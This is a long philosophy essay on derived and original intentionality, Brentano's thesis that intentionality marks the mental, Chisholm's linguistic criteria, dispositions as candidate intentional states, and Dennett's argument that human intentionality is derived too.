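# Derived and original intentionality and the search for a mark of the mental

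## What is the difference between derived and original intentionality?

Intentionality is the property of being about, or directed at, something. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) note in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about an iceberg, but an iceberg is not about anything. The term comes from the Latin *intendere*, to aim at or stretch toward. Medieval logicians used the noun *intentio* for roughly what philosophers now call a concept. The modern discussion starts with Franz Brentano, who argued in 1874 that all mental phenomena have intentionality and nothing else does.

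Words and maps are also about things, but they have no minds. Philosophers usually explain this by saying that their intentionality is *derived*, meaning that they have it only because minds use, design or interpret them in a certain way. A thing has *original* intentionality if it does not get its aboutness from the intentionality of anything else, and the standard candidate is a person's thoughts. Philosophers disagree about whether the distinction is sound and about what could give anything original intentionality.

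### A belief, a desire and a map

Suppose Marta believes that the corner shop sells milk, wants some milk, and owns a map of the neighborhood that shows the shop. Her belief, desire and map all have directedness, which means they are about something beyond themselves (a shop, milk and some streets, respectively). Each also has a content, which is the way it presents things. The belief, for example, presents the shop as selling milk.

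Beliefs, desires and maps can fail because they have contents. If the shop stopped stocking milk last week, Marta's belief is false. If the city has since closed a street, her map is inaccurate. A desire cannot be false, but it can go unsatisfied. Philosophers call it misrepresentation when a belief or a map presents things as they are not, and any theory of content has to allow for it. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, illustrated this with the verb "to mean". Nobody can sensibly claim that a patient's spots meant measles but that the patient did not have measles. But three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full even when the conductor is mistaken and half the seats are empty. Only the bell can misrepresent, and Grice called its meaning nonnatural and the meaning of the spots natural.

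Two thoughts about the same object can also differ in content. The ancient Greeks called Venus Hesperus when it appeared in the evening and Phosphorus when it appeared in the morning, and took it for two stars. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains that they could therefore believe something of Hesperus and deny it of Phosphorus without being irrational, even though they were thinking of the same planet. We always think of a thing in some way and not in others, a feature called aspectuality. Ordinary relations lack it. In an example from Dennett and Haugeland, Jones is the Mad Strangler. A man sitting next to Jones is therefore sitting next to the Mad Strangler, but he may hope that Jones will marry his sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will.

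Stranger still, the object of a thought need not exist. Cleopatra could not have kissed Caesar unless there was a Caesar to kiss, whereas criminologists can admire Sherlock Holmes, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*. It is tempting to reply that Holmes at least exists as an idea, and that the admiration is for the idea. But someone who wants a two-ton diamond already has the idea of one, and is no happier for it. A more promising answer separates content from reference, the relation between a word or thought and the real thing it picks out. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, suggests that the name "Zeus" has a content, just as "Saul Kripke" does, and that the content of "Zeus" happens to pick out nothing. (A minority of philosophers prefer to say that there really are objects that do not exist.)

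Directedness and content usually occur together, and many writers treat them as one property. Steiner (2019), in *Untangling the Knot of Intentionality*, argues that they are two properties and that a state could in principle have directedness without content. Some philosophers think certain emotions are like this. The possibility is important to anyone who looks for intentionality in what animals do before they can describe anything.

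Intentionality is easily confused with intending and with intensionality. Intending to do something is only one of many mental states that have intentionality. Marta's intention to go to the shop is about the shop, but her belief about the shop has intentionality too. "Intensional", with an *s*, describes sentences. A sentence is intensional if replacing one of its expressions with another that picks out the same thing can change the sentence from true to false. "John believes that Dolly the sheep is famous" may be false even if John believes that the world's most famous sheep is famous, and Dolly is that sheep. Some philosophers have hoped to use intensional sentences as a test for intentionality, but Speaks finds that the test fails in both directions. "The blue line represents the St. Joseph River" reports aboutness but isn't intensional, since it stays true if we use another name for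 the river. Other sentences are intensional but don't report aboutness. It may be true that mammals are more prone to heart failure than flatworms because they have hearts, and false that they are more prone to it because they have kidneys, even if exactly the same animals have both.

### The list, the sign and the thought

Marta writes "milk" on a slip of paper. The marks are about milk, in that she can read them later and buy the right thing, but nothing in their shape ties them to milk. If English had developed differently, the same four letters might have meant gravel. They are about milk because English speakers use them that way and because Marta wrote them as a reminder. A road sign with a leaping deer works the same way. A highway department put it up to warn drivers, and when a student steals it and hangs it over a bed, it no longer warns anyone about deer.

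Marta's thought that she is out of milk seems to be about milk without her having to read it or anyone else having to interpret it. Daniel Dennett and John Haugeland describe the resulting picture, in which sentences and diagrams are extensions of the minds that use them, and minds are the source of all the meaning in the world. Dennett himself rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality. In 1981, Haugeland used the terms "original meaning" and "original intentionality" for what thinkers seem to have and what smoke signals and writing seem to get from thinkers. He noted that one reason for crediting a book's opinions to its author is that a book pays no attention to what it contains.

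A gas gauge is a less clear case. Its needle is about the fuel in the tank, and engineers designed it to indicate the fuel level. But the needle would rise and fall with the fuel even if nobody ever looked at it, and some philosophers have tried to explain original intentionality in terms of that kind of dependence.

John Searle preferred the word "intrinsic" to "original". In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he compares saying "I am thirsty", saying "My lawn is thirsty", and saying that a certain French sentence means "I am very thirsty". Someone who is thirsty has a state that involves a desire to drink, whatever anyone thinks about it, and this is intrinsic intentionality. The French sentence really has that meaning, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. The lawn has no intentionality. We talk as if it were thirsty because it lacks water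 and we would be thirsty in its place. Searle calls this as-if intentionality and insists that it is not a kind of intentionality.

Searle insists on this distinction because he thinks that those who drop it end up finding minds everywhere. He quotes a pharmacology article that credits the gut with intelligence and a "highly developed decision making ability", and asks whether anyone seriously thinks the gut decides things as the brain does. A falling stone, too, behaves as if it wanted to reach the center of the earth. This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that regular behavior is enough for intentionality. It is less effective against someone who requires more, for instance that treating a system as a believer should let us predict what we could not easily predict otherwise, a test the stone fails. Searle also grants that we may not know what to say about marginal cases such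 as fleas and grasshoppers.

### Four meanings of "non-derived"

Much confusion comes from the word "non-derived" itself, along with its near-synonyms "original" and "intrinsic". A philosopher who applies it to a state may have any of these claims in mind:

- The state does not get its intentionality from other intentionality.
- Its intentionality does not depend on an observer.
- Its intentionality does not rest on convention.
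- Its intentionality is not a matter of relations to other things.

They are easily run together because the word "milk" on Marta's list fails on every count. Other examples pull them apart.

Derived intentionality need not be conventional. In one of Grice's examples, a man draws a picture of Mr. Y being too familiar with Mrs. X and shows it to Mr. X. No convention gives the drawing its message, since nobody has ever made one like it. But its intentionality is still derived, as it carries the message only because the man means to inform Mr. X of something and is not just doodling.

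A feature can be relational without depending on an observer. Searle points out that people often oppose "intrinsic" to "relational", so that the moon has its mass intrinsically but is a satellite only relative to the earth. He does not use "intrinsic" in that sense, and the moon would still be a satellite if no one saw it. Some mental states may also be like this. Neander, in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist* (2015), describes cells in a toad's brain that fire rapidly when something long and thin moves past lengthwise, as a worm does, and so set off the toad's attempt to catch it. On the theories known as teleosemantics, what this firing represents depends on its biological function, which depends on what such firing did for the toad's ancestors. The content is therefore relational, since a duplicate toad with no ancestors would lack it. But it does not depend on an observer, because natural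 selection is not one and the ancestors did not have to interpret anything.

Wilson, however, argues in *Meaning Making and the Mind of the Externalist* (2010) that natural selection is too coarse to distinguish one effect of an organ from the others that always accompany it, so a mind has to pick one out. If he is right, the toad's state depends indirectly on an observer. The example still shows that calling a state "relational" is a different objection from calling it "observer-dependent", and that the two need different evidence.

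The remaining two ideas, dependence on an observer's attitudes and dependence on other intentionality, are the closest. If a thing's aboutness depends on an observer's attitudes, then it depends on other intentionality, because attitudes have intentionality. The reverse does not follow. Suppose that reference passes from speaker to speaker, as Saul Kripke proposed for names. A pupil who has only heard of Napoleon in class can then think about Napoleon partly because the teacher could. The pupil's thought depends partly on other people's intentionality, but no one needs to interpret it. Neander defines derived intentionality as the kind that comes "at least in part" from other intentionality that exists independently. Taken literally, this would make a great deal of ordinary human thought derived. One could reply that the pupil gets only the link to a particular man from others, while the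 ability to think about anything at all is the pupil's own. That seems right to the extent that a parrot in the same classroom gets no thoughts about Napoleon, but it doesn't explain where the ability comes from.

In what follows, "original" means only that the intentionality does not come from other intentionality.

### The regress argument

Why suppose that anything has original intentionality? The list is about milk because Marta intended it as a reminder to buy milk. But her intention is about milk too, so the question comes up again. If the answer is that her intention borrowed its aboutness from a third thing, the third thing must also have had some to lend. In steps:

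1. Some things are about other things.
2. Whatever has derived intentionality gets it from something else that has intentionality.
3. So if all intentionality were derived, every source would need a further source.
4. A chain of sources that is finite and never loops back has a last member, and the last member has no further source.
5. So either something has original intentionality, or the chains of borrowing are endless or circular.

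An endless chain of derived intentionality is implausible. It would need infinitely many things with intentionality, but there are only finitely many notes, sentences and thinkers. It would also be an odd explanation. If everyone who lends a hundred dollars must first borrow it, we can say where each lender got the money but not how there came to be any.

Circular accounts of intentionality shouldn't be dismissed too quickly. If two notes each read "this means whatever the other one means", neither means anything. But thought and language might depend on each other while each is also tied to the world and to what people do. Then neither would have intentionality without the other, and the natural conclusion is that the whole arrangement has original intentionality, although no part of it does alone.

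One can also deny the opening step. Eliminativists hold that nothing in the mind is really about anything. Content pragmatists agree that mental content is not real, but would still ascribe it in psychology where doing so serves a researcher's explanatory aims. Neander objects with a version of the regress. An aim to explain human vision is itself about human vision, so the pragmatist has used one case of intentionality to account for another. Pragmatists can answer that they meant only the contents that scientists assign to brain processes, and that whole people really do have aims. Neander replies that they then need an account of those aims.

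The regress argument gives good reason to look for a source of content. Although people often take it to show more, it doesn't establish that the source is the individual mind or that there is only one source. A community's shared practice would stop the regress, and so would the biological functions of a toad's brain, if either could provide content without drawing on content from elsewhere. Different contents could also come from different sources, just as every child has a mother but not all children have the same mother.

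Original intentionality can have an explanation. On Neander's account, it is either a basic feature of the universe or arises from facts that are not themselves about anything. Most recent philosophers have assumed the latter. Speaks quotes Jerry Fodor's slogan for this view: "If aboutness is real, it must really be something else."

### Does language borrow its meaning from thought?

The most popular way to end the regress is to appeal to thought. After riding past the kangaroo paws in King's Park, Wilson believes they are flowering, so he tells someone that they are. His words mean what they do because of what he thinks. The general thesis is that language derives its meaning from thought.

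Grice's essay contains the best-known attempt to explain how the borrowing works. It starts with what a speaker means on an occasion. Grice proposes that the speaker must intend to produce a belief in an audience, intend the audience to recognize that intention, and intend this recognition to help produce the belief. The first intention is not enough, because a person who leaves B's handkerchief near a murder scene wants the detective to suspect B but does not mean by the handkerchief that B is guilty. Adding the second is not enough either. Herod, presenting Salome with the head of John the Baptist, wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this, but the head would convince her anyway. The third intention explains the difference between the drawing of Mr. Y and a photograph of the same scene. The photograph would alarm Mr. X even if he came across it by accident, while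 the drawing would alarm him only if he took it as an attempt to tell him something.

On this account, a speaker means that it is raining if the speaker intends an audience to come to believe that it is raining through recognizing that intention. What an expression means in general is then, roughly, what people intend to bring about by using it. The intentionality of language is derived, because it is explained entirely by intentions and beliefs.

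The analysis faces several counterexamples. A student in an oral exam means what she says without intending to make the examiner believe it, since the examiner already does. Speaks (2009), in *Introduction, transmission, and the foundations of meaning*, adds the case of an unfaithful husband who tells his wife, "I love you, though I know you won't believe that." He means that he loves her, but he cannot intend her to believe it if he is sure that she won't. Speaks thinks similar cases will work against other versions of the analysis, since a speaker can sincerely add that the audience will not form whatever state of mind the analysis says the speaker must intend to produce. People also use words in private thought, with no audience at all. These cases don't refute the broader thesis that language depends on thought, since it could do so through what speakers believe rather than what they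 intend, or in a way that nobody has managed to spell out. But half a century of repairs that each brought new counterexamples is a reason to be less confident in that thesis.

On Searle's simpler account, mental states have "conditions of satisfaction": the belief that it is raining is satisfied if it is raining, and the desire for rain is satisfied if it rains. Someone who says "It's raining" and means it deliberately gives the sounds the same condition as the belief, so that they too can be true or false. As Searle writes in *Intentionality* (1983), quoted by Steiner, "I impose Intentionality on my utterances". The intentionality of language therefore depends, for Searle, on that of the mind. He explains beliefs and desires by comparing them with statements and orders, but Klawitter notes in *Intentionality of perception* that he does so only for teaching purposes.

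Wilfrid Sellars, in his 1956 correspondence with Roderick Chisholm, maintained that we understand what it is for a thought to be about something by extending to thoughts the terms we already use for speech. Chisholm held the opposite, and most philosophers have sided with him. But Michael Dummett held that the intentionality of thought depends on that of language, and Donald Davidson held that each depends on the other. Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language*, defends the communitarian view that public languages help make people's thoughts what they are.

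Infants and animals seem to think, which is the obvious problem with putting language first. A child learning the word "dog" apparently has to notice dogs, and to notice that her father is talking about one, before she has the word. Steiner counts this against Dummett, whose view would leave creatures without language unable to direct themselves at anything around them. But the objection may not apply to all thought, since a toddler's ability to attend to a dog does not show that anyone could think about mortgages or prime numbers without language. Steiner takes a middle position, on which creatures without language are directed at things in their surroundings, but their states come to have content, and so to be true or false, only with linguistic practices.

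## Is intentionality the mark of the mental?

A mark of the mental is a feature that all mental phenomena have and that nothing else has. Franz Brentano proposed intentionality for this role in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). Brentano's thesis, as philosophers now call it, consists of two claims:

- All mental phenomena are intentional.
- Only mental phenomena are intentional.

The claim that all mental states are about something and the claim that only mental states are could each be true without the other. A pain that was not about anything would refute the first, and a mindless thing that was about something would refute the second. Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, observes that most philosophers of mind reject the thesis as obviously false, and asks why Brentano would have proposed it if it is so easily refuted. Part of the answer is that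 Brentano meant something different by it.

### What Brentano meant

Moran (2013) explains in *Intentionality* that Brentano set out to separate "psychic" from "physical" phenomena to define the subject matter of what he called descriptive psychology. Brentano wrote that every mental phenomenon "includes something as object within itself". In judgment we affirm or deny something, in love we love something, and so on. He added that no physical phenomenon is like this.

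Brentano's claim that no physical phenomenon has intentionality is about things that appear to us, such as a color, a landscape someone sees or a chord someone hears, rather than about physical objects like stones and brains. Hearing a chord is mental and has the chord as its object, while the chord has no object. Textor (2017) points out in *Brentano's Empiricism and the Philosophy of Intentionality* that this leaves open whether hearing is a brain process. Brentano argued against materialism, but on other grounds. Later philosophers often took his thesis to mean that nothing physical could have a mind. Crane avoids this by asking only whether anything *non-mental* has intentionality. If mental states turn out to be physical, some physical things have intentionality, and the thesis can still be true.

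Brentano's word "inexistence", which has caused more confusion, means that the object exists in the mental act, not that it fails to exist. He did not properly address nonexistent objects until 1911, when he remarked that a person who thinks of something must exist but the thing need not. Because an ordinary relation requires both things to exist, he suggested calling thought "quasi-relational". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the passage at length.

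Textor's main complaint is that modern readers take the thesis for a definition, which would have to explain the mental by means of something we already understand. The word "of" is no help, since an infection can be of the ear and an eclipse of the sun. Brentano's own pattern is no better, because in digestion something is digested. On Textor's reading, Brentano thought that we can get the concept of the mental only from examples, as we get the concept of red, and his talk of objects and directions was meant to draw our attention to what the examples share. A wine taster does something similar by asking whether you get hay in the nose. (Directedness wasn't Brentano's only way of picking out the mental, either. Kriegel notes that he also relied on "inner perception", our awareness of our own mental acts.)

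This is a plausible reading of Brentano, but it makes the thesis less useful for deciding which systems have intentionality. We can't find out whether a toad has it, for example, by recalling a toad's experience and attending to it. A single mental state without an object would also still refute the thesis, because Brentano, according to Textor, arrived at the "all" claim by induction.

### Is a pain about anything?

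Searle wrote in 1983 that "some, not all, mental states and events have Intentionality," and he thought this too obvious to need an argument. Pain is the most popular example of a mental state without intentionality. If someone asks what the pain in your ankle is about, the natural answer is "nothing". Colin McGinn argued that we distinguish a visual experience from what it is an experience of, but draw no such distinction for pain.

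Brentano's answer was that a sensation of pain does have an object, namely the pain. One might support this with a case in which a pain wakes a sleeper. It seems the pain must have been there before the sleeper was aware of it, so the pain and the awareness are two things. Crane replies that an unconscious event in the brain may have woken the sleeper and then produced the pain.

Crane prefers the theory, which he takes from David Armstrong and Michael Martin, that feeling a pain is a way of perceiving one's own body. Someone with an ache in her hand cannot concentrate on the ache without concentrating on the hand, which would be hard to explain if the ache were an object inside her mind. Crane also argues, in his entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that two pains could feel exactly alike except that one seems to be in the left hand and the other in the right, and that this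 is a difference in what they are directed at.

On this theory, pains also have the two features that philosophers usually look for in intentional states. First, their objects need not exist, since people who have lost a leg sometimes feel pain in the missing leg. These people feel as if their body extends further than it does, not as if there were a pain in mid-air where the leg used to be. Second, pains have aspectuality, meaning that they present their objects in a particular way. A pain in the ankle presents the ankle as an ankle, not as an arrangement of tendons, bone and muscle, though that is what an ankle is.

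Voltolini (2013), in *The Mark of the Mental*, raises three objections:

- A pain can seem to be in a leg without being directed at a leg. We merely take it to be there, as we see a straight oar as bent when it is half in the water.
- A pain could seem to be nowhere in the body. Suppose laser beams meet at a point in the air, and a beam from that point strikes someone's brain and causes pain. The victim might say that the pain was out there in the air, where there is no limb, real or phantom.
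- Pains move. If a pain travels from a toe to a finger, its object changes, and Crane is inclined to think that a pain's object helps to make it the pain it is. He would then have to say that one pain has stopped and another has begun.

The comparison with the oar seems to help Crane, because seeing a straight oar as bent is a standard case of misrepresentation, and only a state with intentionality can misrepresent. The laser case, if it is possible, shows that the object of a pain need not be a part of the body. Crane's later paper *The Intentional Structure of Consciousness* allows the object to be a "part or region" of the body. That is still too narrow for a pain in the air, but even that pain would seem to be somewhere. The moving pain is a problem only for the further claim that a pain's object makes it the pain it is. Crane could give up that claim, since we can watch one dancer and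 then another without having to count two episodes of watching.

Crane's defense stretches the word "directed" to some extent, since nobody ordinarily says that an ache is about a hand, and an ache is neither true nor false. But the wider sense is still meaningful, because a pain can seem to be in a place where there is nothing to hurt. Things are then not as they seem, which is a reason to say that the pain has content, at least about its location. The defense doesn't show that the *hurting* is directed at anything, and Crane accepts this. He claims only that every mental state has some intentionality, not that intentionality is all there is to it, and he mentions the nagging quality of a toothache as something that intentionality seems not to account for.

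### Anxiety without an object

Searle's examples of mental states without intentionality were nervousness, elation and undirected anxiety. Suppose Marta wakes up anxious and can't say what she is anxious about. Crane thinks her inability to say shows little, because people aren't always the best authorities on what is in their minds. But he also rejects the reply that her anxiety is about its unknown cause, because a mental state need not be about what causes it. A drug could make a man hate his neighbor, for example, without making him hate the drug.

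Crane starts by asking what undirected anxiety has in common with anxiety about, say, an exam. They must share something that the anxious person can notice, or Searle could not appeal to what is obvious to us. If the shared feature is not directed at anything, it must be a bare quality of feeling. Philosophers call such qualities *qualia*, and those who believe in them usually allow that they could be switched, so that green things might look to you the way red things look to me. By the same reasoning, contentment might feel to someone exactly as anxiety feels to Marta. Crane finds this very hard to believe. He suggests, following Jean-Paul Sartre, that a mood is a way in which the world appears to someone. To an anxious person the world seems potentially disturbing, and to a depressed person it seems colorless, with nothing worth doing.

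This argument is weaker than the one about pain. A believer in qualia could say that color qualities can be switched but dread is unpleasant by nature, even when it isn't about anything. Voltolini also finds the whole world an odd object for a mood. The object of an intentional state is supposed to be something that might not exist, and it is unclear how anyone could be depressed about a world that did not exist.

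It may be better to ask whether a mood can get things wrong. Depression apparently can, because nothing seems worth doing to a depressed person even though many things are. Part of recovering is that things come to seem worth doing again. The jitters after a fifth cup of coffee are harder to classify. Perhaps the world seems slightly threatening to the drinker, or perhaps the drinker just has shaking hands and an unpleasant feeling. If we insist that the jitters must present the world in some way *because* they are mental, we assume that all mental states are intentional instead of testing that claim. The claim is therefore plausible for pain and depression, but unproved for moods in general.

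Crane also defends it to answer Richard Rorty's complaint that pains and beliefs have nothing in common "except our refusal to call them 'physical'". If Rorty was right, "mental" is a label for an accidental collection, and the philosophy of mind has no single subject. This explains why someone might want a mark of the mental, but it isn't evidence that there is one. The mark also doesn't have to be intentionality; Voltolini, for one, proposes consciousness.

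### Sentences, pictures and tree rings

Books, pictures and maps seem to be counterexamples to the claim that only mental phenomena have intentionality, because a book can be about whales without having a mind. The usual reply is that their intentionality is only derived.

Tree rings call for a different answer. A stump with eighty rings shows a forester that the tree was about eighty years old, and it would have had those rings even if nobody had ever counted them. So if the rings are about the tree's age, this doesn't depend on anyone's mind. But the rings cannot misrepresent. In a severe drought a tree may fail to add a ring, and a forester who counts the rings will then get the age wrong, but the mistake is the forester's. The rings mean the tree's age only in Grice's natural sense, as spots mean measles. According to Crane's encyclopedia entry, some philosophers hope to explain mental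 content with simple causal regularities like the one between smoke and fire, and misrepresentation has been their great difficulty. So tree rings have at most a possible ingredient of intentionality.

### Chisholm's test

Roderick Chisholm tried to make Brentano's thesis precise in *Perceiving* (1957) by turning it into a claim about language. He hoped to show that we need intentional sentences to describe the mind but not to describe anything else. Place (1996), in *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional*, sets out Chisholm's three criteria for an intentional sentence. A sentence needs to meet only one of them.

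1. *Failure of existential inference.* The sentence names or describes something, but neither it nor its denial tells us whether there is such a thing. "I own a spaceship" implies that there is a spaceship. "I want a spaceship" does not, and neither does "I do not want a spaceship".
2. *An independent clause.* The sentence contains a smaller sentence, and neither it nor its denial tells us whether the smaller one is true. It may or may not rain tomorrow if I hope that it will, and likewise if I don't.
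3. *Failure of substitution.* The sentence is intensional, with an *s*, so swapping two names for one thing can make it false. George Eliot was Mary Ann Evans. But if Andrew believes that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*, it doesn't follow that he believes that Mary Ann Evans wrote it, an example from Oderberg's talk handout *Finality Revived* (2014).

Chisholm needed the third criterion because of verbs such as "see" and "know". Nobody can see an apple that isn't there or know something false, so sentences with these verbs do not meet the other two criteria.

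The criteria still leave out part of the mind. "Marta is watching a heron" implies that there is a heron, and it stays true whatever we call the bird. Place finds that sentences with "watch", "look at" and "listen to" meet none of the three criteria, though watching is surely mental. The criteria also let in things that are not mental. C. B. Martin and Karl Pfeifer noted in 1986 that a machine may be capable of affecting the clouds so that it will rain tomorrow. Tomorrow may be rainy or dry whether or not the machine has this capability, so the sentence about the machine meets the second criterion, as the one about hoping does.

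Crane rightly concludes that these logical features are clues to intentionality but can't be what it consists in. Reports of thoughts often have the features because thoughts can be about what doesn't exist and always present their objects in some way, but sentences can also have them for other reasons.

### Is solubility directed at dissolving?

Martin and Pfeifer went beyond criticizing Chisholm and argued that all the usual descriptions of intentionality, including those that do not mention language, also fit physical dispositions. A disposition is a tendency or capacity to do something in certain conditions. One of their examples is a substance that is soluble in aqua regia, a mixture of acids strong enough to dissolve gold. We cannot say what this solubility is without mentioning immersion in aqua regia, so the solubility seems to be directed at an event that may never happen.

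Place thought some of their examples were contrived and tested the idea on two simpler ones, Joe, who wants to eat an apple, and a pane of glass that is liable to break.

| Feature | Joe's desire | The pane's brittleness |
|---|---|---|
| Its object may never come about | Joe may never eat an apple | The pane may never break |
| We have to describe it by its object | It is a desire *to eat an apple* | It is a liability *to break* |
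| Its object is indefinite | He wants no apple of a particular size or color | It is not liable to break into any particular number of pieces |
| Substitution can fail | He may want the red apple on the left but not the apple Jane picked, though they are the same apple | Place found no parallel |

Martin and Pfeifer concluded that philosophers had described intentionality badly and that its real nature must be something else. Place concluded that they had described it well, that Brentano was wrong about what has it, and that it is the mark of the dispositional. George Molnar agreed in *Powers* (2003) that physical powers have real intentionality, though he did not think that they represent anything. The disagreement is partly about words, since everyone accepts that an unbroken pane is brittle. The substantial question is whether Joe differs from the pane in any important way.

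Place's claim is too strong in one respect. Oderberg points out that some dispositions are certain to manifest. A mortal creature will die, so mortality isn't directed at something that may never happen. But this does little to support Brentano's thesis, because seeing and knowing also require their objects to exist.

The substitution test is more promising. If a fire could have burned George Eliot, it could have burned Mary Ann Evans, whatever anyone believed about her name. Andrew thinks of her under one aspect and not another, but a fire does not act on her in this way. This looks like a real difference between minds and fires. But Place, following Donald Davidson, holds that substitution does not fail in this way when we describe animals and infants, because they have no words of their own for us to misreport. If so, a test that excludes the pane of glass also excludes the toddler. One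 could answer that creatures without language also take things in one way and not another, as when a dog barks at its owner in a strange hat and calms down after smelling the owner. Aspectuality would then be a matter of how a creature perceives and recognizes things, and failure of substitution would be only one sign of it.

*Why the Mark of the Dispositional is not the Mark of the Intentional* (Voltolini, 2020) discusses an odder example of the problem, which Anders Nes gave in 2008. Suppose there are no metal pretzels and no passions for shrimp-flavored ice cream. The two phrases then apply to the same things, namely none. A ball could still be disposed to attract a metal pretzel, but it would not be disposed to attract a passion for shrimp-flavored ice cream. So the ball's disposition seems to have both of the features by which Crane had defined intentionality: its object need not exist,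 and it matters how we describe the object. The example is less damaging than it looks, at least on the second feature, because being a pretzel and being a passion are different properties and the ball responds to only one of them, whereas Andrew thinks of one woman in two ways.

Crane replied that thoughts *represent* their objects and dispositions do not. Voltolini objects that in this debate "represents" just means "is about", so the reply repeats the difference it was supposed to explain. Crane might instead mean that thinkers have physical symbols in their brains, but that is only one theory of thought, and thoughts would still be about things if it were false.

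Voltolini's own solution is that a thought always has a particular object, which may or may not exist. When Sean Connery thinks about the Loch Ness monster, he is thinking about a particular thing, Nessie. The ball is not disposed to attract any particular pretzel, real or unreal. If we imagine two situations in which it attracts a metal pretzel, nothing settles whether it is the same pretzel in both. This is correct about the ball, but many desires also lack a particular object. Marta wants milk, but no particular carton, real or unreal. Voltolini distinguishes being about an object from having a content, so he could say that her desire has a content but no object. He would then need another way to distinguish desires like Marta's from dispositions.

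Textor gives a different reply on Brentano's behalf. He argues that we can learn what it is for a magnet to be disposed to attract iron by watching magnets, but can learn what it is for a thought to have an object only by being aware of our own thoughts. He infers that having such a disposition and having an object are different features. That does not follow, since we can learn about the same feature in different ways, as when we find out about heat by touching a stove or by reading a thermometer. Textor also needs the premise that awareness fully reveals the nature of intentionality, which anyone who hopes to explain intentionality scientifically will reject.

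I think the clearest difference is better put in terms of error, because a pane of glass that never breaks has not got anything wrong.

Unlike a belief, the fragility of a pane of glass cannot be false, and nothing has failed if nobody ever throws a stone at the pane. If dispositions are directed at anything, they have directedness without content, a combination that Steiner thinks is possible in principle. Whether we then call them intentional depends on whether we use the word for directedness or for content.

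### Only minds have original intentionality

A natural way to repair the "only" claim is to say that only mental phenomena have *original* intentionality. Sentences, pictures and maps are then no longer counterexamples, because their intentionality is derived.

The amendment does not rule out dispositions. Salt would be soluble even if there had never been any minds, so any directedness its solubility has is original. Anyone who wants to exclude solubility must still argue that this directedness isn't intentionality. States of living bodies remain in dispute too. A seedling bends toward the light, and cells in a toad's brain fire when something wormlike passes. Neither response gets its directedness from anyone's interpretation, but the seedling has no brain, and it is not obvious that the firing of the toad's cells is a mental state.

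Crane's encyclopedia entry raises a different worry, that the amended claim may be trivial. If we came across something with original intentionality, we would probably take that to settle whether it had a mind. The claim would then be true only because of how we use the word "mind", and it wouldn't help us decide what has one.

To make the claim informative, we would need an account of original intentionality that does not already mention minds. But such an account might also fit mindless things. Smoke may qualify if causal connections are enough, and so may the seedling if biological function is enough. A defender of Brentano could add conditions until only minds qualified, but would have to show that each condition was needed for something to be about something, and not just to exclude mindless things.

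## Is any intentionality original, or is ours derived too?

Brentano's defenders and most of his critics agree that people's thoughts have original intentionality, but Daniel Dennett denies it. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), he argues that natural selection designed us much as engineers design machines, so if a machine's intentionality is only derived, ours is too. The essay also appeared in his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987), and he returned to the argument in *The Myth of Original Intentionality* (1990).

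### The intentional stance

Dennett's argument depends on his view of what it is to have beliefs and desires. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do, and we could use any of them to predict a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, we would work out the move from the computer's circuits and the currents in them. From the *design stance*, we would assume that the computer will do what its makers designed it to do. From the *intentional stance*, we would treat it as an agent with beliefs and goals. If we assume that it wants to win and knows its queen is under attack, we can predict that it will probably move or protect the queen. *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality* (McCarthy, 1990) treats the three stances as complementary.

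For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behavior where other methods would be far too slow. It doesn't matter much how the system works inside. Millikan (2021) explains in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* that one believer might consult a huge look-up table while another processes sentences in its head.

Critics have complained that Dennett's view makes having a mind a matter of choice. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, notes that their attacks on the idea of a stance "we are free to adopt or not" have often been intemperate. Dennett reasonably answers that we can choose to treat a stone as a believer, but not whether doing so will help us predict what it does. However, he accepts a consequence that many philosophers reject, that if two interpretations of someone work equally well, there may be no further fact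 that makes one of them correct.

Millikan thinks that Dennett has the stances in the wrong order. Suppose you can see one corner of a sheet of paper, and the ink marks on it look like the streets in one part of Stockholm. You wouldn't expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of the city unless you thought that someone had drawn a map. We have likewise seen only a tiny part of what any animal might do. We have reason to expect more rational behavior only if we think that natural selection, or something it produced, designed the animal to be rational. This explains well why the intentional stance works, but Dennett could accept it and still say that having beliefs consists in the behavior and not in its history.

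### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett's simplest example is a soft-drink machine built in the United States. When a customer puts in a quarter, the machine's coin tester enters a state Dennett calls Q and accepts the coin. Sometimes a worthless metal slug also puts it into Q. We call that a mistake, but nothing in the mechanism makes it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters-or-slugs. It is a quarter detector only because the people who designed, built and own it want it to accept quarters.

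Suppose someone now ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters. The two coins have different pictures but the same weight, thickness and diameter, so an ordinary vending machine can't tell them apart. Accepting a quarter-balboa is a mistake in the United States, whereas in Panama the mistake is accepting a US quarter.

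For Dennett, when accepting a balboa stops being an error depends on why the machine is there. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise picked it because it would accept balboas, its acceptance of the first balboa is correct, even if its counter still includes ten years of American coins. If it went to Panama by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing. But someone in charge may soon notice that it is useful and put it to work, and from then on its acceptances of balboas are correct. Somebody's choice therefore determines whether the machine is in error, even though the choice doesn't change the machine at all.

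Few philosophers would object to saying that no deeper fact settles what a vending machine's internal state is about. When Dennett raised the example with Jerry Fodor, Fodor replied that it was irrelevant, because artifacts have only derived intentionality. The disagreement is about people. Dennett imagines that Jones, who knows horses well, travels to a planet that has schmorses instead, and sees one. Only trained biologists with special equipment can tell a schmorse from a horse. Fodor and Searle would say that there is a fact about whether Jones mistakenly believes that he sees a horse or correctly believes that he sees a schmorse. Dennett thinks that we should interpret Jones by the same rules as the machine, and that there is no deeper fact about what he believes.

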